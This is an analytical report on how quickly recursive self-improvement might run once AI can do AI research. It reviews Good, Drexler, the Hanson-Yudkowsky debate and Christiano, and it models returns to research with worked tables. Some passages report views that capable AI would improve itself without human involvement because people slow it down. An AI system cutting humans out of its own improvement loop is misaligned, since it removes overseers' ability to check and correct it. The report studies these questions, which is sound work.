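# How fast recursive self-improvement could run once a capable AI system exists

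## What recursive self-improvement is and which stretch of time is being measured

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. The British statistician I. J. Good (1965) described the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, long before any machine could attempt it. He considered a machine that far outdid the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could do the same. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

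The argument gives a reason to expect a loop, but no estimate of how long each cycle takes. "Unquestionably" may also be too strong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that an explosion need not follow if improvements become harder to find, or if the loop runs short of something AI cannot supply.

The name came later, and Cunningham and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, with popularising it in 2001 and 2008. People have used it inconsistently since. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found three meanings. Some writers mean any feedback from AI abilities to AI development, some mean only feedback strong enough that the growth rate keeps rising, and some mean only growth that needs no people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, for example, uses the term for a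 system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, which the company says it does not yet have. The broad meaning works better for a question about speed, because AI could be speeding up research a great deal while people still do part of the work, and a definition that required full autonomy would miss that.

### What there is to improve

Good expected that designing such a machine would require a better understanding of the human brain or human thought. Developers have since taken a different route, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. Current AI models are neural networks, made of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the connections whenever the network makes mistakes. This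 takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Post-training then refines the result. One of its main methods is reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In mathematics and programming, the reward can depend on whether the answer is correct, so nobody has to grade it by hand. Further gains come at run time, when people use the finished model. Developers let it work through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, which uses more computing power but lets it solve harder problems. They also add "scaffolding", software that turns the model into an agent by giving it tools and a memory and letting it carry out plans.

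Improving an AI system's design means changing its code, data or settings. A researcher might find a training procedure that reaches the same performance with half the chips, write better practice problems for reinforcement learning, or build scaffolding that keeps an agent on course through a longer task. An AI system that can write code and run experiments can in principle make these changes too.

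Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of research on self-improving agents, add one more item that can change. They call it the improver: the mechanism that proposes modifications, evaluates them and selects which to apply. They write a single step of improvement as

X⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = I⁽ᵏ⁾(X⁽ᵏ⁾; Φ⁽ᵏ⁾)

Here X⁽ᵏ⁾ is version k of the thing being improved, Φ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the feedback on how well it performed, and I⁽ᵏ⁾ is the improver, which uses both to produce the next version. If I stays the same at every step, the process is ordinary repeated optimisation, however good X becomes. Recursion requires I to improve as well. In an AI company, the improver is the research staff together with the AI systems they use and the tests they run. A new model that translates poetry more gracefully is a better product but may not make the improver any better. A rising score on general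 tests is therefore weak evidence that the improver is getting better. Liu and colleagues give much the same warning about agents that keep improving under a fixed update strategy.

### A program that rewrites itself, or a laboratory

Good's argument brings to mind a single machine that becomes more intelligent by editing its own code, and much of the early writing on AI risk assumed something like this. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019) argued that very fast progress doesn't require such a machine, and that the direct path to it is to automate ordinary research.

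He supposes that advances in AI let developers automate and speed up all human tasks, a piece at a time. Those tasks include the parts of AI research that people still do, so advances in AI would also automate and speed up the research that produces the next advances. His argument doesn't involve an agent that modifies itself.

Drexler also argued that combining all of AI research in one self-altering agent would make the engineering harder without improving performance. As he put it, "drawing a conceptual boundary around a system does not simplify its contents". AI research consists of loosely connected jobs, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network layouts and designing chips, and none of them requires competence at everything. Each released system can remain fixed while helping people or other software build its successor, so the improvement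 happens in the research process as a whole.

He had modest evidence to draw on. He cited work from 2017 in which programs discovered better network layouts and better rules for adjusting a network's connections, but people still had to define which options the programs could search. He expected this dependence on human insight to last for some time.

Events since then fit Drexler's account fairly well. Anthropic divides its own history into stages. Until 2023 its staff wrote everything themselves, and then they began copying short snippets from chatbots. Agents that could write and edit whole files followed in 2025. Today's agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The final stage, in which models build and train their successors, is dated "20XX?". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that research staff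 at leading companies now hand core tasks to teams of AI systems. Drexler had thought of agents as useful products of AI research, not necessary parts of it, but companies have made them part of it anyway. This does little to weaken his main point, because the agents' code and experiments go into building a successor.

Self-improvement could run much faster if a program only had to edit itself, perhaps with a rewrite every few minutes. A laboratory has to run experiments, train the new model and test it before the new model can take over any research. A round is one trip around this loop, from a working AI system to an improved successor that takes over the research, and people can measure how long it takes.

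Chan and colleagues note that a company can use better software in its own research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Discussions of very fast progress therefore focus on the software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates through better algorithms and data alone, with the stock of chips held fixed.

### Three intervals

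Good went from the capable machine to the explosion in one sentence. Between today and the far end of his argument there are three stretches of time, and discussions of "how long until superintelligence" often run them together:

- Interval (a) runs from today to a system able to do AI research.
- Interval (b) runs from that system to a loop that sustains itself.
- Interval (c) runs from the self-sustaining loop to superintelligence, meaning AI that clearly exceeds the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

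This report is about the lengths of (b) and (c), whereas most forecasts of when "human-level AI" will arrive concern (a). The lengths are largely independent, so someone can believe that a capable system is twenty years away and that everything after it would take six months. Chan and colleagues make both kinds of estimate in one paper. For (a), they tentatively extrapolate that AI systems will be able to carry out AI research projects of several months by mid-2028. They also calculate how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation, and the result would be the same if full automation came in 2050.

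When the measured period begins depends on what counts as "able to do AI research". One candidate is a general learner, a system that can learn most intellectual tasks, including AI research, without its makers rebuilding it for each one. The argument that a year would be enough starts from a team able to build such a system, though the system may still have to learn how to do AI research. Cunningham and colleagues use a stricter condition called R&D automatability, which is met when AI can make technological improvements on its own that at least match those of human researchers, at equal cost. They add that a company in this position might still employ human researchers because new methods spread slowly or regulation requires it.

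Interval (b) ends with what Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without added researchers, chips or other outside input. Suppose a company freezes its staff and data centres. The acceleration is self-sustaining if the company's software takes eight months to double in efficiency, then six, then four and a half. If the doublings instead take eight months, then ten, then thirteen, progress is slowing, which can happen even where AI does all the work.

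Self-sustaining acceleration is easy to confuse with an older marker, "crossover". *Superintelligence 6*, part of a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), discusses his notion of crossover as the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than other people's work on it. A laboratory could pass crossover and never reach self-sustaining acceleration, because improvement that comes mainly from the system itself need not speed up. The acceleration could also come first, if AI help became strong enough while a fixed human staff still did part of the research. It would then begin before AI could do all of the research, and interval (b) would shrink to nothing. On a rough calculation from September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback was still too weak to sustain itself but appeared to be strengthening.

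The end of interval (c) also depends on how superintelligence is defined. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines it as being more capable than large organisations of people, not just individual experts, which makes the interval longer. The paper also counts recursive improvement as only one of four routes to superintelligence, alongside scaling, new technical paradigms and large collectives of cooperating AI systems. Some of the progress during (c) might therefore come from extra chips and money rather than from recursive improvement.

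"Intelligence explosion" has at least two meanings in this literature. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for the mathematical case in which AI capabilities become infinite in finite time. Chan and colleagues use it to mean that advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. Someone can therefore forecast an explosion in the second sense without forecasting one in the first.

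### Two yardsticks

That second sense includes one of the two usual measures of speed, the number of years of earlier progress compressed into one year. If AI advances as far in 2030 as it did in the previous three years, the speed-up is three. A speed-up is always a ratio, so interpreting it requires knowing the baseline, which may be an earlier period or the same period as it would have gone without AI help. A company that doubled both its pace and its chips since last year has a speed-up of two compared with last year, but probably less compared with the same year without AI help.

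The other measure counts doublings in algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency doubles when reaching a fixed level of performance takes half as much computing power. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, better algorithms had cut the training time needed to match it by a factor of 700. That is between nine and ten doublings in seven years, or about one every nine months.

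For large factors, people switch from doublings to orders of magnitude. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings, so the GPT-2 figure comes to a little under three orders of magnitude. Genewein and colleagues use this unit to measure "effective compute", which combines three trends. Each year, chips give about 1.5 times more computing per dollar, spending on them grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms become about 3 times more efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to one order of magnitude a year. Any speed-up from recursive self-improvement would come on top of this growth.

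The two yardsticks can give very different impressions of the same events. In an idealised calculation by Chan and colleagues, AI does all the research and no shortage of chips or data slows it down. The first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before it. After nine doublings, about 17 months have passed and progress is running more than ten times as fast as at the start. Nine doublings at the original pace would have taken about 40 months, so the average speed-up over the whole period is about 2.4.

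Neither yardstick measures ability directly. Genewein and colleagues regard it as unsettled whether new capabilities grow in proportion to effective compute or whether each equal step in capability needs several times more compute than the last. In the second case, even rapid doublings would produce only steady progress. Chan and colleagues face a related difficulty, since nobody knows how to weigh a system that does the same work more cheaply against one that can do something new. The number of doublings between a capable AI researcher and superintelligence is therefore unknown, and an estimate of interval (c) has to assume a number.

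## The argument that a year would be enough

Suppose a team has built a general learner and cares only about making it more capable. The argument that a year would then be enough has four premises:

1. A general learner can learn to do AI research.
2. Once it has learned, the team can copy it and run the copies faster than people can think.
3. The team will put the copies to work on the system's own design at once.
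4. The gains do not run out early: each improvement leaves more within reach, and the improved system finds them soon enough.

Therefore the loop is running within a year.

Nobody appears to have published the argument in exactly this form. It is a reconstruction from several texts that contain parts of it.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that the gains do not run out, because the other three imply only that a lot of AI research would start soon. Suppose the first round takes three months and every round makes research 25% faster. If each improvement takes as much work to find as the last, the team completes seven rounds in a year, and the seventh takes a little over three weeks. If the work grows by 25% each time, every round takes three months and the team completes four. If it grows by 50%, the rounds get longer and the team completes three. The system can learn, copy itself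 and work on its own design equally well in all three cases. None of the premises contains a length of time, so the three-month figure also has to come from outside the argument.

### Where the year comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early, similar argument in a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints along with their longer exchange of blog posts from 2008. Yudkowsky described a small team of programmers who combine a few new insights with published ones, work in a basement for a while, and create an AI smart enough to reprogram itself, which leads to an intelligence explosion. His scenario includes most of the argument's premises but not the one-year timeframe.

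Alex Zhu gave the one-year figure in an essay on zero-shot reasoning, posted on the forum LessWrong on 1 July 2018. He used the term for the ability to get something new and complicated right on the first attempt and to know that it is right. In a footnote, he defined a recursively self-improving AGI (artificial general intelligence, a concept similar to the general learner) as one that can complete an intelligence explosion within a year. By the end, it would have found something close to the best possible algorithms for intelligence per unit of computation. He also expected the most powerful systems to improve themselves without human involvement, since people would slow them down.

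So Zhu's year is part of a definition, and he didn't derive it. It also covers the whole explosion, intervals (b) and (c) together, whereas the argument above concludes only that the loop is running, which is the end of (b). The loop could be running within a year and still take a decade to reach superintelligence.

The story is still told. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* retells a version in which AI automates its own software research, moves on to other fields using mostly synthetic data, and can transform the world less than a year after it began improving itself. The article raises the concern that the necessary data won't be available.

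### A year measured against what

The day after Zhu's essay appeared, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarised it in *Alignment Newsletter #13* (Shah, 2018), where he mostly disputed the need for formal proofs. He also questioned Zhu at length in the comments, asking whether "an intelligence explosion within a year" was relative to human intelligence or to the previous AI system, and on what measure.

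What the argument claims depends on the starting point. Shah expected that no intelligence explosion would look fast to the next most intelligent system at the time. If AI improves through a long series of systems, each a bit better than the last, the final year starts from a system already far beyond people. The system at the end of that year would be vastly more capable than people but only modestly more capable than the model from a month earlier. Shah added that if an explosion took something like a million rounds of improvement, people would have systems much smarter than themselves to help them through most of it.

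The one-year argument starts with a capable system in an otherwise ordinary world, but weaker systems may already have been doing part of the research for years. If so, they will have given the team better tools, but they will also have found many of the easiest improvements. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

Shah also doubted that Zhu's end point exists. He had a strong intuition that there are no optimal algorithms for intelligence, because what counts as intelligent depends on the situation. Children, for example, do better than adults at working out unusual causes in unfamiliar settings. Any learner has to balance exploring new options against using what it already knows, and no single balance is best everywhere. He mentioned the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method beats all others when averaged over every possible problem.

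These are good reasons to drop the idea of a perfect algorithm, but the one-year argument doesn't need it. A system that improves itself has to get better at AI research in this world, where problems share a lot of structure, so an average over every possible problem has little bearing on its progress. Without a perfect algorithm as the endpoint, the argument needs another measure, and one option is years of progress at the ordinary rate. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses this measure and puts the probability at about 60% that more than three years of progress would fit into less than one, and at about 20% that more than ten would. Either outcome would count as "an explosion within a year", although the second threshold is more than three times the first.

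### How quickly a general learner could learn AI research

Almost by definition, a general learner can learn AI research. It is less clear how long that would take, and a year leaves little time to learn slowly. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued that knowledge requires interaction with the world, which takes time.

Sotala (2017), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, approached this question through research on human experts. Experts become good by building mental representations that they use to recognize what matters in a situation and predict what is likely to happen next. Building these takes feedback as well as practice. Weather forecasters and chess masters quickly find out whether they were right, and they develop real skill. Stockbrokers and intelligence analysts often don't get such feedback, and experienced ones may be hardly better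 than beginners.

Sotala replies to Hibbard that feedback can come from existing material. Chess players improve mostly by studying published games, guessing the grandmaster's next move and then looking it up. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from records of human games and by playing against itself. Its versions trained for perhaps a year in total, whereas Lee had been a professional since 1995, so Sotala describes a twenty-fold advantage in learning speed. An AI system could also study a vast number of games at once. Sotala thinks that mathematics and software security could be learned in much the same way, but that physics would probably need new experiments.

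AI research falls somewhere between mathematics and physics in how much it depends on experiment. A general learner could read every published paper and the accompanying code in a short time, and it could test many small ideas within minutes. But finding out whether a new training method still works in a very large model requires experiments. Go doesn't have this problem, because its rules fit on a page and a computer can simulate the game perfectly.

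Sotala found no practical lower limit on the time AI would need to reach superhuman ability, and concluded that days or weeks remained plausible. Not finding a reason why the process must take long leaves a year possible but doesn't make it likely. His analysis does answer Hibbard on the parts of AI research that people have already written down. For the other parts, people can now get better evidence than analogies with chess by giving AI systems real research tasks and seeing which ones they fail.

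### Copies, and a team in a hurry

The claim about copying is the least controversial of the four. A team that has one trained system can run as many copies as its chips allow, and each copy can pass what it learns to the others far faster than people can read and write.

Zhu imagined that millions of years' worth of human thinking might take place within hours, and Shah put the chance of this at roughly zero for the first AGI. Fitting even one million years of thinking into ten hours would take around 880 million copies of the system working at human speed, or nearly nine million working a hundred times faster. Doing it in a year would take a million copies at human speed, so the one-year argument requires far fewer copies than Zhu's version. It may not need even a million, since the whole field of AI research employs far fewer people than that.

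Sotala notes that many of the advantages he describes depend on how much computing power the system has. Running more copies also uses chips that the team needs for experiments. So the premise is true as stated, but it covers only how much thinking the system could do. The argument needs separate evidence for how quickly that thinking would lead to better AI.

The argument partly assumes that the team will have the system work on its own design, since it concerns a team that wants capability above all. Zhu's reason to expect such teams was that more capable AI gives people more of what they want, so there will always be an incentive to build it. He doubted that any society could prevent its development forever. Even if countries cooperated on AGI, he gave only a 50% chance that they would also cooperate on holding back an intelligence explosion.

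His essay did not recommend recursive self-improvement, though, because he thought it was very unlikely to be safe unless a system could prove, under reasonable assumptions, that each change would preserve its goals. He didn't think careful thought was enough, because it misses errors in blind spots. For example, a plan with 20 steps that each have a 99.9% chance of working has a 98% chance overall. If three of those steps actually have only an 80% chance each, the overall chance drops to about 50%.

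Shah thought this requirement was too strict. In his view, a faulty change would usually make a system worse at its work without making it dangerous, and the system could notice this and undo the change, or test the change on a copy first. He pointed to OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2. One version had a serious bug and still learned to beat people.

This disagreement is mostly about safety rather than the time that caution takes. But even a reckless team has to test its changes, as in Shah's procedure, if it wants to know whether they help. Eurisko, a program from around 1980 that could rewrite its own rules, sometimes changed itself in ways that stopped it from working, and its programmer had to notice and restart it. A team that skipped testing would save some time each round but lose at least as much later.

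Chan and colleagues report that the companies already give core research tasks to AI agents, which largely settles the question of motive. The companies didn't wait for a general learner, so "at once" was, if anything, too late an estimate. This again makes it hard to say when the year begins.

### Whether one small team can keep finding improvements

In the 2008 debate, Hanson disputed the idea that the gains would keep coming. He asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. The company keeps the improvements to itself, uses the better tools to make still better ones, and plans to stop only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He said that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three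 in human history had been large enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson also gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools and assembled a skilled team to do it. In 1968 the team showed the public the first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had the right invention, an early start and a clear idea of where to go, so if UberTool could ever work, it should have worked for him. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools don't seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson's explanation was that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

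Yudkowsky answered with a factor he called "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of production. He believed this was a large part of why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the idea. A mouse makes it quicker to edit a document, but it doesn't make the person using it better at inventing things. In terms of Liu and colleagues' equation, Engelbart's tools improved a small part of the improver but not the most important part, the researchers' brains. An AI system that does AI research could improve that part as well.

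That difference is a reason to give Engelbart's failure less weight, but somebody still has to find the thousands of small insights. A million copies of a capable system, working inside a single company, might be the large community that Hanson had in mind. But the copies would share the same training and perhaps the same blind spots, unlike a real community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky later argued that AlphaGo Zero counted against Hanson, who had stressed the value of accumulated culture and of many separately developed components. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, learned Go without any human games and overtook centuries of accumulated human knowledge of the game in about three days of training. This shows that a simple design can produce a very fast rise in ability. But people designed AlphaGo Zero, and it did nothing to improve its own design, so it isn't evidence that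 a self-improvement loop keeps going.

### A threshold or ordinary automation

In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Soares and Bensinger (2022) returned to the disagreement and defended the emphasis that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also worked, had placed on the idea. In 2003 no approach to AI worked well, so it was reasonable to guess that researchers would first have to understand intelligence and could then build a small, clean "seed AI" that would take over improving itself. Deep learning instead produced large, opaque systems. Soares and Bensinger conclude that AI might do drastic things before it does much self-improvement, but they still think it plausible that early general reasoners could get a big boost from working on their own design.

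Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, replied in the comments. He understood the institute's view to involve a threshold, often written as k > 1, where k is the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. An AI below the threshold improves parts of its own design and then gets stuck. Once it crosses the threshold, progress accelerates without human help, and very quickly compared with earlier progress.

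Christiano saw no reason why AI should become superhuman at improving AI much earlier than at other work, since improving AI is just one of many things people do. He expected AI to automate some parts of the research while people still added value in others, so the pace would rise gradually over years. On this picture, k passes 1 well before anything dramatic happens, because a self-sustaining process can still be slow.

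Nate Soares answered that he wasn't thinking particularly of the threshold for self-improvement. He guessed that he and Yudkowsky had sometimes conflated it with other thresholds, such as whatever humans crossed and chimpanzees did not. He still expected sudden shocks of that sort. He also said that self-improvement is easier to start in a clean mind than in a huge opaque model. This weakens the one-year argument, because it is most convincing when the system can read and edit its own design, and today's systems are opaque.

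Christiano also expected AI to develop new designs slightly faster than people do before it develops them radically faster. Another participant objected that abilities can arrive abruptly. For example, the first model able to combine ideas from two distant fields might produce five useful ideas when no earlier model had produced even part of one.

So far the evidence supports Christiano's view of how the process starts. AI has taken over work at Anthropic in stages, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback does not yet sustain itself. There could still be a threshold further on, and Christiano's view also allows for a fast year. He thought a takeoff that lasted weeks or came from a small team was very unlikely, but that growth models left a reasonable chance of a fast one.

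### Whether research itself shows the gains running out

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made a broader objection in 2017. He argued that science already improves itself, since its discoveries give scientists better instruments and methods, yet its progress looks roughly linear even though it has absorbed vastly more people and money over time. He said this was because each field gets harder as it advances, and whenever one part speeds up, another becomes the bottleneck. He also held that intelligence is always specialised to an environment, so a brain can't simply become more intelligent in general.

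Yudkowsky replied that this last argument would also imply that humans could not have gone far beyond chimpanzees. Human brains are specialised too, yet people have done so, in environments for which evolution never prepared them. Sotala adds that the size of the birth canal and the brain's need for energy, among other things, limit human intelligence, and that there is no obvious reason why more intelligence should stop being useful at the same level. These arguments make a low ceiling unlikely, but they give little indication of how fast a system could approach a high one.

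Chollet's point about science is harder to dismiss. LessWrong's *recursive self improvement* partly answers it by distinguishing self-improvement from recursion. People pass on knowledge and infrastructure, but they have never learned to modify their own brains. Science has therefore advanced without upgrades to the brains doing it, and an AI system that could upgrade its own equivalent could do better. It would still meet harder problems and new bottlenecks, and researchers would need to measure whether the gains outweigh them. The one-year claim depends more on this premise than on the other three, and general argument has done the least to settle it. Researchers can test it by tracking how much research effort each further gain in efficiency takes.

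Christiano's view is also testable. He predicted that by the time AI doubles the pace of AI research, technically similar systems will be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year in other fields, with a median guess of about a trillion. If AI doubles the pace of research while earning little elsewhere, that would be considerable evidence for the threshold view.

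## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

To test whether the gains run out, researchers estimate the returns to research, r, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles. Once AI systems do the research, progress can accelerate without more chips or people if r is above 1, but each doubling takes longer than the last if r is below 1.

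### Earlier versions of the idea

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked how much thinking ability a system gains when it uses the ability it has to improve itself. His example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons, so the k of the threshold view is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, just above the threshold of 1. Its output doubled only every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had reached the same k on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. So k determines whether the reaction grows, but its speed also depends on how long each generation of neutrons takes.

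Yudkowsky also described how self-improvement could stall if the gain from research grows only with the logarithm of the work. If 1,000 units of work produce a gain of 6.908, adding that gain to the work and trying again produces a gain of 6.915, and further rounds barely increase it.

Yudkowsky found history ambiguous on whether each improvement in AI would make the next one easier. Chess programs needed exponentially more computing power for steady increases in playing strength, which suggests that self-improvement would peter out. But better algorithms also let Deep Rybka 3 achieve a rating about 500 points higher than that of IBM's Deep Blue with a fifth of the computing power. He concluded that no single growth law covers all such cases, and that researchers should model the causes of the growth curves.

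Bostrom proposed a simple ratio, which *Superintelligence 6* summarises:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected optimization power to rise once AI contributed to it. He also thought recalcitrance might be low, partly because a system could quickly read everything on the internet. The reading guide's author doubted this in the comments, since a project would probably have used up such easy gains on its way to human-level AI. Developers now train their models on much of the internet long before the models can do research, which supports the objection.

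The ratio is true by definition, so it can't show how long anything takes until someone finds a way to measure its two parts.

### The condition for acceleration

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a simple example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, so the first doubling takes two months. The same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

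If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers need a month and a half, and progress speeds up. The pace stays constant if each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the last, because the workforce has also doubled.

Chan and colleagues express the same idea with an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software, and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) describes what extra researchers contribute. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of the software:

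growth rate = E^λ / A^β

This closely resembles Bostrom's ratio of effort to resistance. If β is 1 and a company keeps the same human researchers, every doubling of A halves the growth rate.

Now suppose that AI systems do all of the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient to run, the chips can run twice as many researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the equation gives

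growth rate = c × A^(λ−β), where c = k^λ

The growth rate rises as the software improves if λ > β, or equivalently if r = λ/β > 1, and falls if λ < β.

This ratio agrees with the definition of r in terms of cumulative effort. When λ is 1, the equation implies that A^β is proportional to the total research done so far. Doubling that total doubles A^β, so A doubles 1/β times, and 1/β is r.

The assumption that E rises in proportion to A is somewhat doubtful. It makes sense for improvements that reduce the cost of running a system. But some improvements reduce the cost of training, and a company can use those to train a more capable system instead of running more copies. Chan and colleagues assume that the extra capability is worth proportionally more researchers, but call this assumption potentially questionable.

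The proportionality also requires AI to do all the research. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If employees spend 0.5% of their working time searching, the company saves 0.05% of its working time, so its next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast.

### A worked example

In this model, each doubling of software efficiency takes q = 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ = 1, then β = 1/r and q = 2^(1/r − 1). If the first doubling after full automation takes two months, making the software 1,024 times as efficient (ten doublings) takes 2 × (1 − q^10)/(1 − q) months, or 20 months when q is 1.

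| r | Work per doubling, relative to the last | Time per doubling, relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Total for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 3 days | 7 months |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 3 weeks | 13 months |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 months | 20 months |
| 0.7 | 2.69 | 1.35 | 29 months | 9 years |

The rows differ only in r, yet the total time for all ten doublings ranges from seven months to nine years. Fitting them into one year requires an r of about 1.23. Progress can accelerate, and even count as an explosion in the mathematical sense, while the ten doublings still take more than a year.

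Meeting the deadline also depends on the starting pace. Forethought guesses that full automation would shorten the doubling time from about six months to a month or two. If the first doubling takes one month, an r of about 0.95 is enough for a thousandfold gain within a year. Chan and colleagues start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, an estimate of the current pace, which would require an r of about 3 for the same gain.

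Two processes with the same r can also accelerate at different rates, because the ratio between doubling times depends on λ − β. The calculation by Chan and colleagues in which progress becomes ten times as fast after 17 months uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. A λ above 1 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, which seems optimistic if researchers duplicate some of each other's work. With the same r and a λ of 1, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months.

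The equation also has a problem at the point when research is automated. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough chips to run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. They divide the text its chips can generate in a day by the text an AI agent generates on a task that takes a person a working day. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers, so the workforce might grow a thousandfold or more. With a λ of 1, a thousandfold increase would cut a doubling time of 4.5 months to about three hours. Neither Forethought nor Chan and colleagues assume a doubling time anywhere near that short.

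One explanation is that the first systems able to do all the research may need a lot of computing to run. Forethought notes that they might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. If the workforce really did grow a thousandfold and progress only became a few times faster, λ would have to be far below 1, at least for such a sudden increase. Then r would also be below 1, unless β were much lower than people think.

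Progress can continue for some time even if r is below 1. With an r of 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, Forethought calculates that software would improve about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. That is perhaps similar to the current yearly improvement from software and chips combined, but it would happen when AI could already do all AI research.

### What the records of past research suggest

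People can estimate r before AI does all the research, because human researchers also use up the easy ideas. The method is to compare how quickly software efficiency has grown with how quickly cumulative research effort has grown. If efficiency doubles every nine months and cumulative effort doubles every eighteen, efficiency doubles twice each time effort doubles, so r is 2.

Forethought's main evidence comes from image recognition. Between 2012 and 2022, the efficiency of training these systems doubled about every nine months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers on computer vision and deep learning. Its median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4.

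Epoch also estimated r for some less closely related kinds of software: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best solution under a set of constraints), 1.6 for how little data a reinforcement learning system needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson compared a typical improvement of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees, which gives an r of about 4. They warn readers to be especially skeptical of this last estimate.

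They then raise the estimates, because the historical figures mostly leave out improvements in post-training and scaffolding, which might double r. The figures also leave out new abilities that don't show up as efficiency, which might double it again. This brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. They lower it to about 0.5 to 2 because researchers might need a growing supply of chips to discover better algorithms.

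That range is too wide to settle the one-year question. In the worked example, ten doublings take seven months if r is 2 and 170 years if r is 0.5. The upward adjustments are also informal judgements, and they matter a lot because the unadjusted estimates closest to modern AI are near 1.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI made newer estimates and argued in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that the debate relies on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI. Together, the three 90% intervals span 0.38 to 3.21, and only one lies entirely above 1.

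The answer can depend as much on what is counted as research effort as on the data. When Ho and Whitfill count the chips used for experiments as about two thirds of the research input, the returns from adding researchers alone fall roughly threefold, to below 1.

### Why human research may be a poor guide

Every estimate of r comes from a period in which people did nearly all the research. Yudkowsky thought that growth curves from such a period might not continue once the researchers could improve too. He gave the example of computing speed, which human engineers had doubled about every 18 months. If the engineers ran on the computers they were designing, the first doubling would take 18 months, the second 9 and the third 4.5, and the speed would become infinite after 36 months. He used the example to argue that it makes little sense to extend the old trend unchanged, because engineers who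 think faster should produce faster progress. He didn't offer it as a forecast.

The calculation assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, so in the later notation its β is zero. Yudkowsky knew that Intel had been investing exponentially more researcher time in each generation of chips. Estimates of r account for this increase by comparing progress with research effort as well as time, so they are better evidence than a trend line. However, they still assume that a better AI researcher is equivalent to some larger number of ordinary ones.

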